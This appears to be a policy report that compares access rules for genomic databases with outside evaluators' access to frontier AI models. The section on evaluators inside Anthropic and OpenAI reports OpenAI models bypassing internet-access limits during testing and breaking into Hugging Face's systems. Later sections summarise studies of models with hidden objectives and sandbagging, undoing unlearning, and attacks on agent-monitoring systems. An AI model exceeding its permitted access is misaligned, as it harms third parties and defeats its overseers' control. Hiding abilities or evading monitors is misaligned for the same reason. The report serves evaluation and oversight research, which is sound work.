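Limits on permitted purpose matter much more for API access to AI models than they did for access to Celera's data. Celera did not mind which disease an academic studied and had little reason to worry about the findings. An AI company's terms restrict the methods a tester can use, and the results may embarrass the company or delay a product. The company can also suspend the tester's account, which gives it power over research in which it has a direct interest.

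A company's right to withdraw access is also a more serious problem for model testing than it was for genomics. A geneticist who lost her Celera subscription kept her discoveries and could continue with the public sequence when it arrived. An evaluator who loses access can publish what she has found, but she can't check whether a later version has the same flaw, and other companies' models are no substitute. The closest equivalent to the copy that *Science* held would be an arrangement giving an independent body the right to run old versions of a model.

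Price affects both kinds of research, but free access can be a particular problem for testers. Google may use prompts and answers from its unpaid services to improve its products, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A test loses much of its value if the next model has trained on the questions. Anthropic's contract rules out training on customers' content, and OpenAI's allows it only if customers agree. Testers who use Google's API outside those places should pay for it, or at least use an account with billing switched on.

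### How social media researchers lost their access

Researchers who depended on free access to social media data have already lost it. Twitter gave academics free use of an API that could search its archive of posts, but ended free access in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Longpre and colleagues write that platforms have also suspended researchers' accounts and sent them legal threats.

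AI companies could cut off outside researchers more completely than social media platforms can. Many social media posts are public, so researchers can sometimes collect them without the platform's help. But a chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked, and using the most capable models requires an account. Google states that it can, at its own discretion, remove the access and credits it gives academics. Kembery and colleagues recommend that companies publish their criteria for extending or withdrawing access, which would at least give researchers some warning.

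The European Union responded to the social media problem with Article 40(4) of its Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a legal right to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen think this could cover AI products built into those platforms, and two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used it to ask Microsoft how the public uses its Copilot assistant. Such a right could help researchers learn how people use a model, but it would not permit them to red-team it.

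## How researchers are vetted, admitted and shut out

A doctoral student can open an API account with little more than a payment card, but she can't apply for controlled-access genomic data in dbGaP, an NIH database. NIH accepts applications only from senior researchers, and their employer must also sign. The process is slow, though its rules are public and NIH tells rejected applicants why. AI companies can admit outside testers much faster, but they choose who examines their own products.

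### An application to dbGaP

According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, applicants must be permanent employees of an institution, either professor-level or senior researchers who oversee laboratory staff. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows can use the data only under an eligible supervisor. These rules give NIH someone in the laboratory with the authority to enforce its terms. But a postdoc can't get data for an idea that doesn't interest her supervisor, and a competent researcher without an institution can't get data either.

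Suppose a professor wants to study whether certain variants bring on heart disease earlier. In her application, she selects the data sets, describes how she will use them, and names her collaborators and her university's IT director. She must also promise not to sell the data, try to identify the people in it, or share it with anyone not listed in the application, according to NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026). The university's signing official, who can legally commit the institution, then reviews and co-signs the application. If someone in her laboratory misuses the data, the university has also broken an agreement.

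The request then goes to a data access committee made up of federal employees. The committee compares the project with what the donors agreed to. If the donors consented only to research on heart disease, the committee can't approve a study of schizophrenia. It also considers whether the work might stigmatise a group of people. It can approve the request, return it for revision or reject it with an explanation. An applicant who disagrees can revise the project and resubmit it, but NIH's guide mentions no appeal to anyone else.

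Several of the most common reasons for rejection are clerical. Applicants list collaborators from another institution, name themselves as the signing official, or attach an ethics approval that does not meet the data set's requirements. Others propose research that the donors' consent does not cover.

Approval lasts a year. The professor must then renew or close the project, and report her publications, any patents and any security problems. NIH publishes the names and institutions of approved users, partly so that donors can see who is using their data and for what.

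### Approval rates and waiting times

NIH's restricted repositories received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 financial year, and the committees approved around 78 per cent. These figures come from *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They count requests, and one researcher may file many. They also leave out anyone who was too junior to apply or whose university refused to sign, but some rejected applicants presumably corrected a form and got in later.

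Getting the data usually takes months. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, included 80 people who had obtained data from dbGaP. For their first application, 30 had waited less than three months and another 30 had waited three to four months. A cancer genomics group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) that its straightforward applications to controlled-access archives took two to three months on average. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months because it needed new agreements and approval from Canada's finance ministry.

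Part of the delay occurs before any NIH committee sees the request. The Santa Cruz group needed several levels of internal review, including one by the university's lawyers. Institutions also differ in the ethics review they require. Among the 80 dbGaP users in the 2014 survey, 16 per cent had needed a full ethics review and 38 per cent an expedited one, while another 35 per cent were at institutions that had waived the requirement or never had one. Even if NIH's committees worked faster, many applicants would still have to wait for their own universities.

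*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of data access committee members, found that 37 per cent of committees needed all their members to process a request, and 41 per cent required a unanimous decision. Most handled fewer than ten requests a month, but 17 per cent received more than 100. Committee work was not explicitly part of the job description for 71 per cent of members. It is hard to see how a careful committee of volunteers could handle 100 requests a month, though it might manage ten.

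The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that researchers also disliked having only federal employees on dbGaP's committees, because this left out the academics and companies that had contributed data. But federal officials have less to gain than rival scientists from rejecting a good project.

### Violations and sanctions

Users must report any breach of their agreement within 24 hours. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations up to July 2018, equal to about 0.1 per cent of the 42,292 approved requests. Some were the fault of NIH or of the scientists who submitted the data. In one case, an investigator submitted a data set whose identifier codes were not random enough (NIH 2018).

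GAO obtained details of another 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024:

| Violation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Published without citing the NIH database | 10 |
| Did research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Broke limits on secondary use, such as a ban on for-profit research | 3 |
| Gave unapproved people access | 3 |
| Failed to remove identifying details | 3 |
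| Other | 7 |

NIH imposed penalties in eight cases, for example by suspending access or requiring a plan to fix the problem. It often imposed none on researchers who reported a mistake themselves and corrected it quickly. This seems sensible, since a researcher who expected to lose access to the data would have a strong reason not to report a mistake.

The low count is only weak evidence that users follow the rules. NIH learned of these violations from annual reports, whistleblowers and the researchers themselves. It did not routinely check whether users had encrypted the data or locked up their servers, and GAO concluded that NIH might be missing violations that nobody reported. NIH therefore vets dbGaP applicants strictly but relies largely on trust once they have access.

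### Vetting people and vetting projects

All of Us, by contrast, uses what the National Academies call a passport model, because access depends more on who the user is than on what she plans to do. A researcher's institution signs one agreement covering its staff, and 1,038 institutions had done so by December 2024. The researcher takes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. She can then start new studies without asking a committee each time, though she must post a public description of each one.

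All of Us can vet researchers less strictly because the data stay on its own cloud platform. According to GAO, the programme audits users at random, and the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. A data holder that can't see what users do with downloaded files has more reason to vet them before granting access.

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million British volunteers, vets both the person and the project. Its policy has been to admit any "bona fide researcher", from a university or a company, in Britain or abroad, for health-related research in the public interest. Staff judge whether applicants are genuine by looking at their employers and research records. This test is more flexible than dbGaP's seniority rule, but it still favours people with a research record.

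"Bona fide" and "public interest" also leave a lot to the judgement of the people applying them, and a genuine researcher can still do work that volunteers did not expect. In 2023 the *Observer* newspaper reported that UK Biobank had given data to companies serving the insurance industry, despite earlier assurances that insurers would not get it. UK Biobank replied that the projects were legitimate health research.

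### Exclusion by country

Since 4 April 2025 NIH has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced the ban two days before it took effect. A year earlier NIH had told its committees to reject new requests from these countries, but had let existing users renew. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the new rule would also end those users' remaining projects (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

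US intelligence agencies had warned that China was collecting American health and genetic data. They feared that a foreign government could use the data to identify and pressure individuals, or to gain a commercial lead in medicine without sharing its own data in return. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, had also found that NIH did not verify that foreign investigators had completed security training, and recommended that NIH assess the risk with national security experts.

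NIH also gave GAO a more practical reason. Requests from these countries averaged more than 2,500 a year, and NIH said it could not review that many with the necessary care. Yet until April 2024 its committees had approved them at about the same rate as everyone else's, and none of the 40 violations NIH reported to GAO involved these countries. So NIH excluded these researchers because of where they worked, without finding that any of them had broken the rules. The lack of reported violations doesn't prove that the data were safe, because NIH would be unlikely to learn of misuse by a foreign intelligence service from an annual report.

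The ban has hurt research. The databases it closed to Chinese users include SEER, a collection of US cancer statistics. Researchers in mainland China published 1,566 papers using SEER between 1999 and August 2020, including 459 in 2019 alone. Fierce Biotech notes that NIH seems to have gone further than the Justice Department rule it cited, which mainly concerned commercial transfers of data. NIH did not answer the outlet's questions about whether American scientists could still work on the data with colleagues in the excluded countries.

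UK Biobank, by contrast, approved applications from China. The *Guardian* reported in the same month as NIH's ban that these made up about one in five of UK Biobank's successful applications.

### The draft policy and the cost of security

In a December 2025 draft, NIH (2025) also proposed extending controlled access to far more kinds of data. The draft would require it for 11 types, including genomes, individual health records, clinical trial data and images of the head or face. Researchers could share such data openly only if the participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if the law or a treaty called for it. To count as controlled access, an archive would have to check users' identities, review their requests in advance, restrict sharing with the six countries and meet a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. Requiring users to register would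 not be enough.

That standard caused much of the opposition. The first two responses in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) object to it. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists in poorer settings could not easily meet the standard, so it would in effect prevent them from sharing data. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, helps lead studies whose data thousands of investigators use each year. She supported protecting participants, but argued that the standard was designed for government information that could affect national security, and that most of NIH's controlled data carry no names.

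Professional societies made a similar case. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, warned that data analysis could become concentrated in the few institutions that can afford to upgrade their security. It proposed tiers that reflect how likely and how serious harm would be. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) also wanted standards to vary with risk, and asked NIH to pay for the infrastructure and staff that any new rules would require.

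On the other side, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called for strict cybersecurity and consistently enforced access rules to keep American genomes from the Chinese government (FDD, 2026). But it too wanted NIH to reduce the cost of compliance, so the disagreement is partly about who should pay. A large medical school can spread the cost of a secure system over hundreds of projects, whereas a small college may have to buy one for a single professor. If that professor gave up without applying, dbGaP's approval rate would not change.

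### GISAID

Researchers can also get access to a database easily and still be treated badly once they have it. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In early 2007, Indonesia was withholding samples of the H5N1 virus from the World Health Organization's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Laboratories in poorer countries also worried that anyone could download their sequences anonymously from open archives like GenBank and publish first.

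When GISAID opened in 2008, membership was free, but users had to identify themselves and accept a contract. They agreed to credit the laboratories that had produced the data, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share sequences with people who had no account. KEI (2025), a briefing note on data-sharing contracts from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, lists this agreement among open-access initiatives, a description that fits the free membership but not the contract's terms.

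Governments and laboratories trusted GISAID's terms, and no other archive had received data from so many countries so quickly. Chinese scientists used GISAID to share early genomes of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and by 2023 it held more than 15 million coronavirus sequences.

The most prominent dispute over access came in March 2023. Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist in Paris, noticed that Chinese scientists had uploaded genetic data to GISAID from swabs taken in early 2020 at the Wuhan market linked to many of the first Covid-19 cases. She and an international group of colleagues downloaded the data and found DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples that had tested positive for it. After they contacted the Chinese scientists, the data disappeared from view. After the group posted a report of its findings, GISAID accused the researchers of breaking its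 access terms, since the Chinese team's own paper was under review, and suspended their accounts. They denied breaking the terms and said they had offered to collaborate.

GISAID had written the terms, decided who had broken them and imposed the penalty, with no independent body to hear an appeal. That was a problem whichever side was right about the contract. The journal *Science* reported that spring that other scientists had also lost access after disagreements with GISAID, some without understanding why. It found GISAID's governance unclear, apart from the dominant role of its founder, Peter Bogner.

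Users had few ways to respond, because GISAID held much of the world's data. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists had already signed a letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus sequences in fully open archives as well. In 2024 researchers launched an alternative, Pathoplexus, which lets laboratories restrict the use of their sequences for up to a year before they become open. A new database can't quickly replace GISAID, though, because laboratories that trust GISAID have to be persuaded to send their data elsewhere.

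GISAID's defenders rightly point out that many laboratories shared data only because GISAID promised to protect their credit, and that the promise would soon be worthless if GISAID never enforced it. A researcher in a poor country who loses a discovery to a famous foreign laboratory may not share the next outbreak's data. This justifies penalties, but it doesn't explain why GISAID could not publish its reasons for a suspension or allow an independent review. Doing so would probably have made the promise more credible to both sides.

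### How AI evaluators are chosen

AI companies mostly choose outside evaluators by invitation. Anthropic invited METR, and OpenAI invited METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Companies have good reasons to prefer organisations they know, since an evaluator inside the company may see an unreleased model and few outsiders have experience of testing one. But a capable newcomer has no way to apply, and so never receives a decision it could contest. A company that disliked a critical report could also decline to renew the invitation, and outsiders could not be sure why.

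Researchers can apply for some forms of access. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. As at dbGaP, admission depends on who the applicants are and what work they do. The scheme suits a hospital laboratory that Fable's safeguards keep interrupting. It is less clear how it would treat a small group that wanted to find out how much Mythos could help a terrorist, and Anthropic would be deciding whether to admit a group that hoped to criticise its model.

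Government institutes are another route to access. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release under agreements with developers. The institutes don't depend on a company for income, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. However, the agreements are voluntary, and academics can usually take part only if an institute hires or commissions them.

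Finally, a regulator can decide who gets access, as national regulators do under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act when researchers ask platforms for internal data. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish the results free of charge. If they qualify, the regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, orders the platform to provide the data.

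The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. It can't object merely because the findings might be embarrassing. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the platform's request. The regulator can also end a researcher's access if she no longer meets the conditions, but must first let her respond.

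For frontier models, the AI Act comes closest to such a procedure. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access through an API or other technical means. Experts could therefore gain access without the developer's invitation, but only if the Commission appointed them.

### The open letter of September 2026

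Evaluators tried to agree on minimum conditions partly because companies control who is invited. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, as did staff of METR and Transluce, which stood to gain from better terms.

Under the letter's conditions on independence, an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The signatories want companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. One evaluator's blind spots would then matter less, and it would be harder for a company to rely on a single friendly evaluator.

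In a separate condition, the signatories say that companies should not punish evaluators for using reasonable methods, discovering information or reaching unflattering conclusions. They ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding arrangements that make evaluators confident they can stay in business after a critical report. Funding may matter more than the lawsuits, because a company can ruin a small organisation without going to court by ending a contract that supplies most of its income.

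The letter leaves the choice of evaluators to the companies. If a company declined to renew an agreement, the evaluator would have to show that this was retaliation rather than, say, a change of priorities, and the letter doesn't specify who would decide. Under its proposals, evaluators could speak directly to a company's board, so they could at least complain to someone above the team they had criticised. An industry-wide fund that paid evaluators whether or not a company liked their work would protect them better, and the letter's wording on funding would allow one.

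### Models withdrawn by government order

Governments can cut off access that a company has granted. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. In the same month, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how this happened under an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

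For outside researchers, the effect resembled NIH's ban of April 2025. Customers who had broken no rule lost access because of a national security decision, and studies that depended on either model had to wait. The interruption lasted only 19 days, but some evaluators get just a week or so with a model before its release. A government that orders a withdrawal could reduce the damage by exempting approved safety testers, who may be best able to establish whether its concern is justified.

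### Who decides, on what criteria, how fast and with what appeal

The table compares the main gates. A refusal and a suspension are different problems, so the last column covers both where the rules do.

| Gate | Who decides | Criteria | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP | Committee of federal employees | Seniority, employer's signature, fit with donors' consent, country | Usually two to four months | Applicant gets reasons and can resubmit |
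| GISAID | GISAID itself | Real identity and acceptance of the contract | No review of each project | No independent body |
| Invitation by an AI company | The company | The company's view of an evaluator's skill and trustworthiness | Depends on negotiation | None outside the company |
| Application to an AI company | The company | Field of work and type of organisation | Two days is Anthropic's target for individual security professionals; research credits can take months | None outside the company |
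| Article 40 | National regulator | Affiliation, independence, funding, data security, relevance to systemic risk | Platform has 15 days to seek changes, regulator 15 more to rule | Researcher can respond before losing access |

dbGaP's procedure would be far too slow for testing a model before release. Much of the delay comes from checking the same people and institutions again for every project, however, and All of Us avoids that by approving them in advance. Evaluators could similarly pass a security and competence check once, before any particular model was ready, and start work within days when a company had something to test. Someone would have to keep the list of approved evaluators, and it would be worth little if each company could quietly remove names from its own copy.

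Who decides on access matters more for AI than for genomics. Members of a dbGaP committee have little to lose if a heart disease study finds something unexpected, so the lack of a separate appeal does limited harm. An AI company has a direct stake in what an evaluator finds. It also has a legitimate interest in keeping out people who would steal or misuse a model. Article 40 shows how to respect that interest without giving the company the final decision. The company may submit objections, on stated grounds and within a fixed time, to a body that has no stake in the result, and that body decides.

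## Secure environments and deeper access to models

After admitting a researcher, a data holder has to decide whether to send her the data or have her analyze it on the holder's own systems. At first, genomic archives sent the data. Approved dbGaP users downloaded files to their universities' computers, and NIH could see little of what happened next. Newer archives keep the data on their own systems and let researchers log in. AI companies almost never let outsiders copy a closed model, so they have to decide how much an evaluator may see and do without a copy.

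### How group averages can identify a person

The group averages published by a genomic study can reveal whether a particular person took part. Studies used to publish these averages freely because they seemed anonymous. For example, a study of 1,000 people with diabetes might report that 32 per cent of their DNA copies had the letter A at a certain position. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated the risk with a method intended for forensics, where the police may want to know whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture from many people. The method could detect someone who had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the DNA. It also works on a study's published frequencies because they describe the same kind of mixture.

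The test compares three numbers at each variant. Y is the share of the person's own two copies that have the letter A, so it is 0, 0.5 or 1. P is the frequency of A in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is its frequency in the study. Then:

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the study group than to the reference population. Suppose A has a frequency of 30 per cent in the population and 32 per cent in the study, and the person has two copies of it. Then D is |1 − 0.30| − |1 − 0.32| = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02, a slight hint that the person took part. Someone with no copies of A would score −0.02.

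One variant proves nothing, because a study's frequencies always differ a little from the population's by chance. But a participant's own DNA pulls every frequency in the study very slightly towards her, while the chance differences point either way. In a study of 1,000 people, and for variants about as common as this one, a participant's D would average roughly 0.0003, with chance variation of about 0.01. Homer and colleagues' test therefore combines a large number of variants, s:

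T = mean of D ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √s)

As s grows, the participant's average D stays about the same but the uncertainty around it shrinks, so T rises. For someone outside the study, T should stay close to zero. With 10,000 independent variants, the participant would have a T of about 2.9, which an outsider would reach only about once in 500 times. With 50,000, T would be about 6.4, which an outsider would reach less than once in a billion. Researchers in 2008 were already reading several hundred thousand variants per person. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, however, so these count for less than the same number of independent variants.

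Anyone using the test to expose a participant must already have that person's genetic data, and a reference population with the wrong ancestry can produce false matches. A correct match to a study's patient group could still be damaging, because it reveals that the person has the disease.

NIH responded in August 2008, at about the time the paper came out, by moving pooled frequencies from the public layer of dbGaP to the restricted one. The Wellcome Trust also withdrew similar data. Scientists now had to apply to a committee to look up the frequency of a single variant in one of these studies. In 2018 NIH made most such summaries public again because it had decided that the risk to participants was low and the scientific value high. It kept restrictions for studies with sensitive data. The first response was probably broader than necessary, but it was hard to avoid, because in 2008 nobody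 knew how well the test would work outside the laboratory, and NIH could not have recalled the data later.

### Working in a secure research environment

Files of individual genomes posed a much greater risk of exposing participants than averages did. The files had also become too big to send. The whole genomes of UK Biobank's half a million volunteers take up tens of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which few universities could store. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform in 2021 and later ended routine downloads. All of Us and Genomics England, a government-owned company that sequences the genomes of National Health Service patients, have kept individual genomes on their own platforms from the start.

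In a secure research environment, a researcher logs in to a virtual computer that the archive controls. She can analyse the data there with the software provided, but she can't download them. To take out a table or graph, she may have to submit it for output checking. At Genomics England, for example, staff review requests to export results through a system called the Airlock. Reviewers look for anything that might identify a participant, such as a count of three people with a rare disease in one town.

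A table can pose a privacy risk even if it contains no small counts. For example, someone could use a table of 500,000 variant frequencies, each calculated from thousands of people, to run Homer and colleagues' test. A reviewer therefore has to consider what the whole table reveals as well as each number in it.

The main drawback of this security for researchers is inconvenience. These environments often block the open internet, so a program that looks something up in an outside database will fail, and a researcher may need permission to bring in her own software or data. She can't put All of Us genomes and UK Biobank genomes in one place, because neither set may leave its platform. She can analyse each separately and combine the summaries, which works well for many questions but not all. She may also have to wait for her outputs to be checked, and a mistake in her code can mean rerunning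 the analysis and waiting again.

Cloud users also generally pay for processing time, whereas a university that downloaded data could use machines it already owned. All of Us has given new users $300 in credits, enough to learn the system but not to run a large analysis. But remote analysis now lets a researcher at a small college study hundreds of thousands of genomes without buying a data centre or meeting a federal security standard on campus, and it may be her only realistic form of access.

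### Generative models trained on genomic data

A generative AI model can memorise parts of its training data and later reproduce them, so a researcher could carry genomic data out of an archive inside a model's weights, perhaps without knowing it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) deals with this by treating a generative model trained on controlled-access data as a "data derivative", subject to the same contract as the data.

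Approved users may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model, including its weights, only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the model when the project closes, but they can ask to renew the project to continue using it. Under the notice, anyone who pastes controlled data into a public AI tool has broken the agreement.

This is a cautious rule for a risk that varies a lot. A large model trained on a few hundred genomes might memorise a good deal, while a small one trained on half a million might memorise almost nothing about any one person, but NIH treats them alike. Under this rule, other laboratories can't test a published model without going through dbGaP, and once the project closes there may be no model left to test. NIH describes the rule as provisional and says it will issue further guidance. Until it can reliably measure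 how much a model has memorised, it is hard to see how it could safely loosen the rule.

### What a model's outputs reveal about its design

AI companies have a similar problem with the models themselves. When a language model chooses its next word, it converts an internal list of several thousand numbers into a score for every piece of text it might produce, often 100,000 or more. Because the scores all come from a much shorter list, they follow a pattern, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the list's length, which is a clue to the model's size. Charnock and colleagues cite an attack of this kind by Carlini and colleagues (2024), which recovered details of models' design from the probabilities the models returned. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with access to activations and gradients (calculations of how changing each weight would change the output) might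 be able to reconstruct some of the weights.

Like a single variant frequency, a single log-probability looks harmless, but combining thousands of them can reveal confidential information. A company therefore has a reason to withhold log-probabilities from ordinary customers. But it needs far fewer safeguards for an evaluator than for the general public, because it knows who she is, can log every query and can sue her if she breaks the contract.

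Technical tools could reduce the risk further. In a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, a company's model and an evaluator's test can run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. This would also stop the company from preparing for the test. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become faster and easier to run before companies can depend on them at scale. For example, everyone involved currently has to be online at the same time.

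### Access levels

Structured access can range from a few extra queries to near-complete inspection. Charnock and colleagues divide it into access to the model, information about the model and time to test it. They combine these into access levels AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before, and match the levels to the EU Code's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" standards.

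| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to filters |
| Training data | Topics included and left out, subjects covered in safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents, and how the company selected them |
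| Product set-up | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Short statements about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, their design and how well they perform | Nothing further | Exact thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
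| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

An evaluator who can read a model's standing instructions can better judge whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or is only withholding it. Information about the company's own tests also helps. In 2025 OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which is the sort of short statement AL1 calls for. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full transcripts of a company's tests that AL3 provides, an evaluator could check whether the company had tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability.

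According to Charnock and colleagues, the three kinds of access depend on one another but can't replace one another. Log-probabilities, for instance, can save time. If a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice test once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, whereas log-probabilities show the chance directly. But a long file on training data is of little use to someone with four days to read it, and documentation, however detailed, won't reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off.

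Charnock and colleagues believe companies could offer AL2 now. Developers have already provided most of its parts at some point, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities. The researchers knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model before January 2026, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

Even well-connected evaluators often remain at the first level for model access. For its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with answers to a questionnaire. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies went further, letting METR test their most capable internal models, including ones not on sale, and telling it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. This information was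 much richer, but METR still relied mainly on what models wrote and what companies told it.

### What deeper access finds

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides the clearest comparison of access levels. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to give answers that the automated scoring system used in its training would rate highly, including by exploiting that system's supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model without knowing what it was. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only query the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

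Four teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. Searching the data helped them a great deal, so the result supports giving evaluators information as much as it supports giving them the weights.

Other experiments deal with abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. A black-box tester who asks the model about weapons and gets useless answers may conclude that the knowledge is gone. Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that they could undo leading unlearning methods with 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training. They also found that attacks on a model's internals helped to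 predict how well new prompt-based attacks would work. An evaluator who can tamper with a model therefore gets a cautious estimate of what users might one day achieve with prompts alone.

Charnock and colleagues cite that work in support of deeper access, along with research by Taylor and colleagues (2025) on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. But the latter paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, offers only qualified support for white-box access. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising but not reliable. Training was the most effective way to recover hidden performance, and a single correct example could be enough. However, training sometimes improved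 honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Together, these studies strongly support letting evaluators fine-tune models, which is part of AL2. The case for full white-box access is more tentative, partly because the tools for reading a model's internals are still immature. Nearly all the evidence also comes from models that researchers could download or had altered for the experiment, and a frontier model's real flaws may be harder to find at any level of access.

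### One week in practice, 20 days on paper

Practice has fallen furthest short of the framework on time. AL1, the lowest level, requires 20 business days, so evaluators who had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not get even that. Sonnet 4 came out before the EU Code existed, but Sonnet 4.5 came out about two months after Anthropic agreed to sign it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

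In a week, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try familiar jailbreaks, but not much more. Such a short evaluation can make a model look safer than it is. It can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because evaluators may not have time to repeat a test and discover that an alarming result was a fluke.

Companies reasonably object to longer tests because a developer may keep changing a model during the 20 days, so evaluators could end up studying a version that nobody will ever use. Delaying the release until they have finished would cost the company money. One solution is to give evaluators access before the model is finished, so that they can learn the company's systems, prepare their tests and follow each version as it appears. GovAI recommends continuous assessments partly for this reason.

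### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI models bypassed limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research points out that a test of the final checkpoint would have come too late to catch this. To assess such risks, an evaluator needs to see how an AI developer monitors its own AI agents and what it allows them to do.

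METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. GovAI reports that this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second assessment, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

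The arrangements that followed are longer:

| Evaluator and company | Team and length | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
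| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents |

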